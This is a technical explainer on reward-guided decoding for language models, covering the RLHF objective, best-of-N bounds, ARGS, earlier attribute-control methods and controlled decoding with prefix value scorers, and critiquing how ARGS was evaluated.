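# Token-level reward-guided decoding: ARGS, controlled decoding and the comparison with sequence-level search

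## What is reward-guided decoding?

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text. A second model, the reward model, scores text for quality, and the decoding procedure (the routine that turns the language model's predictions into text) uses those scores to favour some continuations over others. The language model's weights, the parameters learned in training, do not change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a better-known method with the same goal, does change them. Much of the theory of reward-guided decoding concerns how closely it can match what RLHF would have produced.

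### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the prompt and the part of the answer written so far (together, the prefix) it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the model computes a fresh set of logits, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $T$ tokens:

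$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for the base model, the frozen model under steering, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Pure sampling occasionally picks from the long tail of unlikely tokens, and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) notes that fluent output commonly requires cutting that tail off. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9.

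We can steer decoding by changing the logits. Adding a number c to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e^c$. In the toy example, adding 1 to the second logit gives the first two tokens a probability of 0.47 each and lowers the third token's to 0.06. Token-level guidance mostly works by adding numbers to logits in this way, and it is hard to know what number to add.

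### Rewards, and the distribution they imply

In RLHF the number comes from people's preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties such choices to scores: if the chosen answer $y_c$ has reward $r(x,y_c)$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ has reward $r(x,y_r)$, the probability of that choice is

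$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from this by maximum likelihood. The best reward model is the one under which the recorded choices were most probable, so training minimizes minus the log-sigmoid of the reward difference:

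$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 points to every answer to a given prompt would not change it, and a reward of zero has no special meaning. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that computes one score from the internal state at the last token. The model is therefore trained to give each finished answer a single score, with no target for any earlier point in the answer.

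A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. A language model that chases its score without limit will find text that scores well and reads badly, a failure that goes by the name of over-optimization. RLHF guards against this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered model $\pi$ has moved from the base model: it is the average, over answers drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The objective is

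$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A large guidance weight w weakens the penalty, so the reward dominates. The symbol β stands for w in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024), but for 1/w in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

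This problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,w\,r(x,y)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,w\,r(x,y)}$$

To see why, multiply the objective by w and rearrange it to get $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^{*}$. This optimum is the base model's distribution over whole answers, with each answer reweighted by the exponential of w times its reward. For example, if the base model has two equally likely answers with rewards 0 and 1, and w = 2, the better answer gets probability 0.88. At w = 0, the optimum is the base model itself.

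Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about $10^{430}$ answers of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a probability from the base model and a score from the reward model. RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) both avoid computing this sum, and both change the model's weights. RLHF samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. DPO, a related method that takes less compute, solves the formula above for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels because the two answers being compared share a prompt.

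Rashid and colleagues suggest applying the reward to one token at a time instead. The normalizing sum then runs only over the vocabulary, which makes it easy to compute. But the reward model must score unfinished answers, and reweighting each token in turn is not guaranteed to produce the tilted distribution over whole answers.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward without retraining. It draws N complete answers from the base model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest reward, so it never has to score an unfinished answer. This old baseline is still used, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques.

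Since best-of-N changes which answers come out, it has a KL divergence from the base model even though no weight has moved. Many papers gave that divergence as exactly log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. It is 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 2.93 nats for N = 50, so five times as much sampling adds only about 1.5 nats. A divergence of 1.40 nats means that the answers returned by best-of-10 are, on a geometric average, about four times as likely under best-of-10 as under the base model.

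The bound is looser when the base model is more likely to produce the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-N soon returns the better output almost every time as N increases. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is less than 0.0002 nats for N = 10 and δ of one in a million. The old formula is therefore usually close for long, open-ended answers, but it can overstate the divergence when the model has only a few plausible replies, as with a yes-or-no question.

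The same paper gives an upper bound of N/(N+1) on the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer scores higher than a new answer sampled from the base model. The bound is 91% for N = 10 and 98% for N = 50. These wins are based on reward model scores, and the rate might be lower if people judged the answers.

### Where a reward can act, and why at decoding time

Best-of-N applies the reward once each response is complete. A decoder can also apply the reward to single tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a middle course, which applies it to blocks of M tokens.

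| Level | What receives a score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The prefix extended by each candidate token | The scores shift the probabilities of the next token |
| Block | N continuations of M tokens each | The best block stays, and N new ones start from there |
| Whole answer | N finished answers | The best answer goes to the user |

Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the base model wrote, so if all N contain a mistake in the first sentence, the answer it returns will too. Token-level guidance can intervene before the model makes the mistake. However, the reward model scores the kind of text it was trained on only in the last row of the table.

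The main reason to apply a reward at decoding time, instead of training it into the weights, is flexibility. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) observe in *ARGS* that RLHF has to repeat its reinforcement learning whenever the reward model changes. With a decoding method, only the reward model has to be replaced. Users can also change the guidance weight from one request to the next. Deng and Raffel (2023) note in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that further training can damage a model's performance on text unlike the training data, and that training one model to be controllable does not carry over to another. A separate reward model can serve several base models. It can also be much smaller than the model it steers, so people who cannot afford to fine-tune a large model can still use reward guidance.

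However, reward-guided decoding requires extra scoring for every answer, whereas training happens once and, as Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge, the improved model then generates efficiently. Deng and Raffel also concede that earlier decoding methods often did worse than further training.

Reward-guided decoding can be combined with training. Lambert describes RLHF as one stage of present-day post-training, alongside instruction tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The base model in a decoding experiment may already have been through some of these stages.

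### From attributes to rewards

Reward-guided decoding methods grew out of research on controlled text generation, which had narrower goals than matching human preferences, such as keeping text on a given topic, giving it a positive tone or avoiding abusive language. That research used models of the GPT-2 generation, which are small by today's standards, and its results now matter mainly for the ideas behind them.

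*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered a frozen GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, using either a list of topic words or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Before picking each token, PPLM computes how the model's internal activations should change to make the text show more of the attribute, and nudges them in that direction three to ten times. Without constraints, this over-optimizes and produces gibberish that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM adds a KL penalty and blends the steered probabilities with the original ones.

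PPLM was slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured it at 3.1 seconds per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which took 0.06 seconds unsteered. Their own method took 0.095 seconds. It uses a small language model that can write under either of two labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Running this model once per label gives the probability of each possible next token under that label. Bayes' rule then converts these probabilities into the probability that the text, with that token added, belongs to the wanted class. The two passes score the entire vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to read every candidate continuation separately.

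What should such a classifier predict? Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had theirs estimate whether the finished text would have the attribute, given only the prefix. They then multiplied the base model's probability for each token by that estimate:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) \propto P(a \mid y_{\le t})\; P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $a$ is the attribute and $y_{\le t}$ the text including the new token. The difference shows in their poetry test. The task was to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear", with a rhyme on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables the method could have written "clear" at once, but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell where the rhyme belonged. Over the opening lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets it met the demands of metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, against 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and zero for the plain model. Here at least,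 decoding beat retraining, though on a task with an unusually crisp definition of success.

DExperts steered a base model with two small language models instead of a classifier. One was trained on wanted text and the other on unwanted text, and the weighted difference between their logits was added to the base model's logits. On 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance that an automatic classifier would label at least one of 25 continuations toxic fell from 52% to 13%. The text also became somewhat less fluent, as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 32. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so these results are little evidence of how the method performs on answers of several paragraphs.

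Written in logarithms, the FUDGE rule adds the attribute classifier's log-probability to each token's score, just as it would add a reward with a weight of 1. In 2023, reward-augmented decoding replaced the classifier with a small trained reward model, but still for toxicity and sentiment, and Deng and Raffel left instruction-following to future work. Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding trains a prefix scorer to predict the final reward of an answer if the base model completes it. ARGS skips that training and adds an ordinary reward model's score for the unfinished text to the base model's score for each candidate token.

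## How does ARGS choose each token?

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) uses two models that an RLHF project would already have: the base model and a reward model trained on pairs of finished answers. Khanov and colleagues did no further training.

### One step of the algorithm

1. The base model computes its logits for the next position, and ARGS keeps the k tokens with the highest ones.
2. ARGS appends each of these candidates to the prefix, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
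3. The reward model reads each text and returns its score.
4. ARGS multiplies that score by the guidance weight w and adds the result to the base model's score for the candidate.
5. One candidate becomes the next token, and the procedure starts again with the longer prefix.

In symbols, the score of a candidate $v$ after the prefix $x_{<t}$ is

$$s(v, x_{<t}) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

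where $r$ is the reward model and the square brackets join $v$ to the prefix. Tokens outside the top k get a score of minus infinity, so no reward can bring them back.

Khanov and colleagues illustrate the rule with the opening "Hacking a bank account". The base model scores "requires" at 0.75, "is" at 0.63 and "can" at 0.51, so greedy decoding would choose "requires" and begin a set of instructions. The reward model scores the opening plus each of these words at 0.32, 0.78 and 0.54, respectively. The printed totals imply a reward weight of 2. Adding twice the reward to the base model's score gives 1.39, 2.19 and 1.59, so ARGS chooses "is", and the sentence goes on to call the act illegal and unethical.

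Khanov and colleagues define the term LM only as the model's output for the token, which leaves open whether it is a logit, a probability or a log-probability. Their released code, deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, uses the raw logit. Rashid and colleagues write the same rule with the log-probability. The two versions always agree, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all candidates at that step. Adding the reward to the plain probability would be a different method. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so at w = 1.5 a reward lead of 0.67 points would override even a token that the base model was almost certain of.

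### A worked example

Suppose that k = 3 and the candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that the reward model gives higher scores to the prefixes that end in less likely tokens.

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Prefix reward | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1.5 | Score at w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | **−0.51** | −0.21 | 2.49 |
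| Second | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.9 | −1.20 | **0.15** | 12.30 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.0 | −2.30 | −0.80 | **12.70** |

At w = 0, ARGS chooses the first token, as greedy decoding would. At w = 1.5, it chooses the second, which is half as likely as the first but has a reward 0.7 points higher. At w = 15, it chooses the third, although that token is a third as likely as the second and its reward is only 0.1 points higher.

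The second token overtakes the first when 0.7w exceeds log 2, or w > 0.99. The third overtakes the second when 0.1w exceeds log 3, or w > 10.99. Any w between these two thresholds gives the same choice at this step, but raising w from 0.9 to 1.1 changes it. A full answer has many such steps, each with its own thresholds, and changing one early token gives every later step a different prefix.

As in training, only the differences between rewards matter. Multiplying all three rewards by 10 would have the same effect as multiplying w by 10, so the effect of a given w depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

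### Taking the maximum or sampling

The example used ARGS-greedy, which takes the candidate with the highest score and therefore always gives the same answer to the same prompt. ARGS-stochastic draws a candidate at random from the set $V^{(k)}$ of the k candidates, with probability

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\,s(v,\,x_{<t})/\tau}}{\sum_{v' \in V^{(k)}} e^{\,s(v',\,x_{<t})/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. When τ is near zero, the top-scoring candidate is almost always chosen, and when it is very large, the candidates are almost equally likely. Khanov and colleagues used 0.7. At that temperature, the three tokens in the example would have chances of 69%, 26% and 5% with no reward, and 32%, 54% and 14% at w = 1.5.

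At a temperature of 1, ARGS chooses each of the k candidates with probability proportional to its base probability times $e^{wr}$. This is the formula for the tilted distribution, applied to one token and an unfinished text instead of a whole answer. Khanov and colleagues present the rule as a trade-off between staying relevant to the context and satisfying the reward model, with w setting the balance, and do not derive it from that formula.

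The ARGS paper describes the method as independent of the size and architecture of the base and reward models. However, the deeplearning-wisc code passes the base model's token numbers directly to the reward model, and its instructions require both models to have the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A reward model from another model family would need a conversion step, and a single token in one model may correspond to only part of a token in the other.

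### The main experiment

Khanov and colleagues ran their main test on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two answers, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. The base model was LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the preferred answers, then trained the reward model from the fine-tuned version. The reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 74.58% of validation pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Answers were limited to 128 tokens. The setting w = 1.5 and k = 10 gave the highest average reward on the validation set.

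"ARGS: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search" reports diversity and coherence as well as average reward. Diversity is the product of the fractions of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in an answer that are distinct, so repetitive answers score low. Coherence is the cosine similarity between two vectors, produced by a separate model, that represent the meanings of the prompt and the answer. This measure detects answers that wander off the subject but doesn't check their logic, and an answer that merely repeated the question would score very high.

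| Decoding method, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.813 | 0.542 |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.824 | 0.470 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |

Contrastive search penalizes tokens that are too similar to the preceding text. None of the first four methods uses the reward model.

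The main result is a 19.56% rise in average reward over greedy decoding (the averages in the table give 19.9%). A percentage is an odd measure of this gain because a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero. If every answer had scored 5 points more, the same improvement would have been 11%. The gain in points, which was 1.14 for ARGS-greedy, is more informative. For two answers 1.14 points apart, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 76% chance that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring one, if the reward model is right.

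ARGS-stochastic allows a cleaner comparison in some respects, because its natural counterpart, top-k sampling, also draws at random and used the same temperature, though with k = 40. The reward was 1.08 points higher with guidance, while diversity fell only slightly, from 0.783 to 0.772, and coherence fell from 0.551 to 0.525. Most of the reward gain therefore remains when the decoder samples.

Khanov and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning. The average reward was 3.98 with greedy decoding and 5.03 with ARGS-greedy. The fine-tuned model had reached 5.73 with greedy decoding. One epoch of training on good answers therefore raised the average reward more than reward guidance did, and combining the two gave the highest average.

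The reward model that guided the decoding also graded the results and had been used to pick w and k, so answers chosen for their reward should score well. The scores are still informative because ARGS used the reward model only on prefixes, and good scores for unfinished text don't guarantee a good score for the finished answer. On this dataset, at least, the finished answers did score well. But the averages can't distinguish better answers from over-optimization, and the reward model was wrong on a quarter of its validation pairs, which left plenty of room for over-optimization.

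The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. All four, including greedy decoding, ignore the reward model, so ARGS has information that the other methods in the table lack. Best-of-N would have been the obvious control because it uses the same reward model, but it is missing from the main tables and from the fuller comparison in the appendix, which has the same four baselines.

ARGS-greedy averaged 1.40 points more than top-k sampling, but a rough calculation suggests that best-of-10 sampling could have done as well. If the rewards of different samples for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. Best-of-10 would then at least match ARGS-greedy if the standard deviation was 0.91 points or more. Khanov and colleagues do not report the standard deviation, so their experiment does not show whether guiding each token was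 better than writing ten answers and keeping the best. Later work compared the two methods.

### GPT-4 as an outside judge

Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 300 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. They shuffled the order of the two answers because models that act as judges tend to favour one position. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4's assessments agreed with people's more than 80% of the time. GPT-4 played no part in the decoding, so its scores are not circular in the way the reward averages are.

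The reported share of prompts on which ARGS-greedy won or tied was 64.33% against greedy decoding and 54.33% against top-k sampling. Counting ties as successes inflates both numbers. Two equally good methods that tie on 20% of prompts would each have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. However, the percentages also show how often ARGS lost, so we can calculate how many ties would eliminate its lead.

| Opponent | ARGS won or tied | ARGS lost | Ties at which wins equal losses |
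|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 193 of 300 | 107 | 86 |
| Contrastive search | 186 of 300 | 114 | 72 |
| Nucleus sampling | 166 of 300 | 134 | 32 |
| Top-k sampling | 163 of 300 | 137 | 26 |

ARGS lost to top-k sampling more often than it won if more than 26 of the 300 comparisons were ties. That is under 9% of the comparisons, and equal scores on a ten-point scale may well have been more common than that. The lead over greedy decoding is safer, because only 86 or more ties would cancel it. Sampling error is also considerable with 300 prompts, at about 5.5 percentage points in either direction.

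The evaluation script released by deeplearning-wisc counts wins, ties and losses separately, so the breakdown should have been available. When the script cannot read two scores from GPT-4's reply, it sets both to zero, which counts as a tie. It is unknown how often this happened.

The two judges also differ on greedy decoding. The reward model scores it above top-k sampling, at 5.73 against 5.48. With GPT-4 as the judge, ARGS did better against greedy decoding than against top-k sampling, which suggests that GPT-4 rated the greedy answers lower. Repetition is a plausible reason. In one of the printed examples, a user wants to put on a musical Christmas light show. The greedy answer repeats the same question about strings of lights three times, while ARGS produces suggestions about LEDs, power strips and a test run. Part of the advantage over greedy decoding may therefore come from avoiding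 loops, which plain sampling also does.

ARGS can still produce repetitive text. When asked about winter gloves, the model replied under greedy decoding that it did not understand the question. With ARGS, it recommended leather gloves, then produced seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also", calling the gloves durable three times. Each of those sentences adds another merit, perhaps because every token has to make the text so far look good. GPT-4's instructions may also have favored such answers, since they mention the level of detail twice among the criteria.

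### OPT models, PPO and DPO

To test whether reward guidance can replace RLHF, Khanov and colleagues used OPT, a family of language models from 2022, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has 349,000 training examples. The base models had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 125 and 350 million. They set w = 2 and k = 10 and tested on 1,000 random prompts.

ARGS achieved higher reward than greedy decoding for every combination of base model and reward model. The larger reward model was used to grade all the outputs, so the runs guided by the smaller one used different models for guidance and grading. Reward still improved in those runs, which is evidence that ARGS was not simply exploiting the quirks of one network. However, both reward models came from the same model family and were trained on the same preference data, so they are likely to share mistakes.

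The ARGS paper compares its method with two ways of training the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model further. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, with the 350-million-parameter reward model supplying the reward. The other is DPO. ARGS uses the same fine-tuned model and reward model without further training.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
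|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Khanov and colleagues call ARGS's reward comparable to PPO's, which is fair for a lead of 0.10 points. They claim a clear advantage in diversity and coherence. In a GPT-4 comparison, ARGS won or tied against PPO 72.33% of the time. It won more often than it lost unless ties made up almost 45% of the pairs, so this result is more robust than the one against top-k sampling.

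The trained baselines look weak, however. A diversity of 0.096 means that fewer than half of the word sequences in a typical DPO answer were distinct, which suggests a faulty training run more than a limit of DPO. The PPO run used the default configuration of a public code library, while the ARGS weight was tuned for reward. The grading also put DPO at a disadvantage, because DPO learns directly from preference pairs rather than optimizing the score used for grading.

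Other groups have since found the opposite ranking. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) started from the ARGS team's LLaMA-7B checkpoint and found that ARGS did worse than DPO when GPT-4 judged the outputs. Rashid and colleagues also report that this kind of guidance did worse than PPO and DPO in experiments on three text-generation datasets and two base models. The claim that ARGS matches training therefore rests on results from one small model, compared with two doubtful baselines.

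### What w and k do

Khanov and colleagues varied both settings on the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. Going from 10 candidates to 40 made little difference, because tokens far down the list are rarely chosen at a moderate weight. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and a token far down the list has 0.001. At w = 1.5, the unlikely token would need a reward 4.3 points higher to be chosen, which is almost four times the average gain that ARGS achieved over whole answers.

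When the reward weight w is high, tokens outside the base model's k most likely could affect the choice, so k acts as a safeguard. However large w is, ARGS can only choose among those k tokens, and with k = 1 it reduces to greedy decoding. As w grows without limit, the base model's ranking within the k candidates stops mattering, and ARGS picks the token that gives the extended prefix the highest reward.

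The weight w had a stronger effect. Average reward rose with w up to a point and then declined. Coherence stayed close to the greedy baseline at w = 0.5 and w = 1 but deteriorated when w was too large.

The fall in coherence is expected, since a higher weight reduces the base model's influence. The fall in reward is more surprising, because in ordinary over-optimization the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards. ARGS scores each candidate token by the prefix it produces, without looking ahead, while the evaluation scores only the finished text. Suppose one token gives a prefix with a reward of 0.9 whose likely endings score 1.0, and another gives a prefix with a reward of 0.5 whose likely endings score 2.0. If w is large enough, ARGS picks the first and misses the better ending. At a lower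 weight, the base model's preference for the second token can still lead ARGS to choose it.

A good value of w therefore has to be found by trial for each setting, since none carries over reliably to a new reward model or kind of prompt. Khanov and colleagues used 1.5 for LLaMA and 2 for OPT. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes ARGS as a baseline, with w = 1.0 on HH-RLHF, w = 0.5 on four other benchmarks, and k = 25 throughout.

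Khanov and colleagues found that a better reward model led to better text, and they left harder tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, to future work. But a more accurate reward model would not necessarily fix the short-sightedness. Accuracy is usually measured on finished answers, as is the 74.58% here, and Rashid and colleagues object that training on finished answers does not determine what score an unfinished one should get.

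## How does controlled decoding score an unfinished answer?

Controlled decoding scores an unfinished answer by estimating the reward that the finished answer would earn on average if the base model wrote the rest. Mudgal and colleagues call this average the value of the prefix, and they train a separate model, the prefix scorer, to predict it.

### The value of a prefix

In this set-up, a token earns nothing until the answer ends. The end marker then earns $r(x,y)$, the reward model's score for the whole answer. The value function is the expected final reward:

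$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The average covers every way the base model might complete the text, weighted by probability. Suppose the base model completes a certain opening with a good answer (reward 1) 20% of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) the rest of the time. That opening has a value of 0.2, however well it reads. Once the answer is finished, its value is its reward.

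Mudgal and colleagues write this function as V*. The asterisk here means only the base model's average, although in reinforcement learning it usually marks the best value that any behaviour could achieve.

The value of a prefix is also the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probability of adding each token. This is the Bellman identity, and it holds because the base model must generate another token before it can finish the answer.

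### The best distribution for the next token

Fix a prefix with value $V_0$, and let $V(z)$ be the value after appending token $z$. A decoder that draws $z$ from a distribution $\pi$ changes the expected reward by the advantage

$$A(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,V(z) - V_0$$

By the Bellman identity, the base model's own advantage is zero. Mudgal and colleagues choose $\pi$ to maximize the advantage, times the guidance weight, minus the KL divergence from the base model at this one step:

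$$J(\pi) = w\,A(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The solution follows in the same way as the tilted distribution did. Let $Z = \sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{wV(z)}$, and define

$$q(z) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{\,w V(z)}}{Z}$$

Writing out both terms of $J$ and collecting the logarithms gives

$$J(\pi) = \log Z - w V_0 - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when $\pi = q$. The best distribution therefore multiplies each token's base probability by $e^{wV(z)}$ and renormalizes. Equivalently, the decoder adds $wV(z)$ to each token's logit and samples as usual.

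Suppose that the base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to token a and 0.3 to token b, and that the tokens have values of 0.2 and 0.8. At w = 2, the unnormalized weights are 0.7 × 1.49 = 1.04 and 0.3 × 4.95 = 1.49, so the probabilities become 0.41 and 0.59.

| w | Probability of a | Probability of b | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
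| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The expected reward assumes that the base model finishes the answer after this token. Always choosing b would raise it by 0.42, to 0.80, but the divergence would be 1.20 nats. At w = 2 the objective would then be 2 × 0.42 − 1.20 = −0.36, below the unsteered model's score of zero.

When the reward is 1 for text with some attribute and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that Yang and Klein trained their classifier to estimate. Their rule uses this probability directly rather than its exponential, so in the example the rule gives probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63. They note that one could add a guidance weight, but they left it out because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

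### Sampling with a prefix scorer

At each step the decoder needs a value for every token it might choose. Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the prefix scorer per generated token, so their scorer has to return values for the whole vocabulary at once, much as a language model returns logits.

A scorer can also take a text and return a single number, as a reward model does. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) use such a scorer in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, where they independently arrived at the same sampling rule. Appending a token produces exactly one new prefix, so the value of choosing the token equals the value of the resulting text. They argue that this scorer is easier to train than one with tens of thousands of outputs, but it has to process each candidate separately. They therefore score only the k most likely tokens and give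 every other token the average of those k values, so the other tokens can still be chosen, unlike in ARGS.

### CD-FUDGE: learning from how answers ended

Nobody can compute the value exactly, since that would mean averaging over all possible endings. CD-FUDGE, which takes its name from Yang and Klein's method, replaces the average with a single sample. The base model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the scorer $V_\theta$ (with learned weights $\theta$) learns to predict that final reward from every prefix of the answer:

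$$\ell_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

One ending may be far from the average, yet the method aims at the right number. For any prefix, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta - r)^2\big] = (V_\theta - V)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The scorer's expected squared error is lowest when it predicts the true value, because the variance of the reward over possible endings does not depend on the scorer. If the true value is 0.2 and rewards are 0 or 1, predicting 0.2 gives an expected squared error of 0.16, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, on average, a gradient step on the squared error against sampled rewards points in the same direction as a step on the error against the true value.

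"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" also proves that training converges to the right answer under stronger assumptions. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to stay large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. This prevents training from stalling at a poor solution, but a neural network may not satisfy the inequality.

The argument holds only if the base model wrote the training answers. If another model wrote them, the scorer learns what reward to expect when that model finishes the text. Yang and Klein met this requirement in their poetry test by training on 10 million texts sampled from the GPT-2 model they later steered.

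The weakness of CD-FUDGE is noise. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a value of 0.2, the rewards of single endings have a standard deviation of 0.4. The gap of 0.6 in the worked example would still be visible after a few endings, but most choices between two tokens change the value much less. Detecting a gap of 0.02 at two standard errors would take about 3,200 endings for each token. A long prefix usually occurs only once in the training data, so the scorer has to pool evidence from similar prefixes.

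### CD-Q: learning from the scorer's own predictions

CD-Q uses the Bellman identity instead. For an unfinished prefix, the target is the average of the scorer's current predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only a finished answer has its actual reward as the target:

$$\ell_Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - v_t\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_{z} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z) & \text{if the answer continues} \\ r(x,y) & \text{if it has ended} \end{cases}$$

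Each gradient step treats the target $v_t$ as a constant, so training moves the prediction toward it. CD-Q borrows from deep Q-learning, which normally takes the maximum over next actions to find the best way to act. CD-Q instead takes the average, because it only estimates what the base model would achieve.

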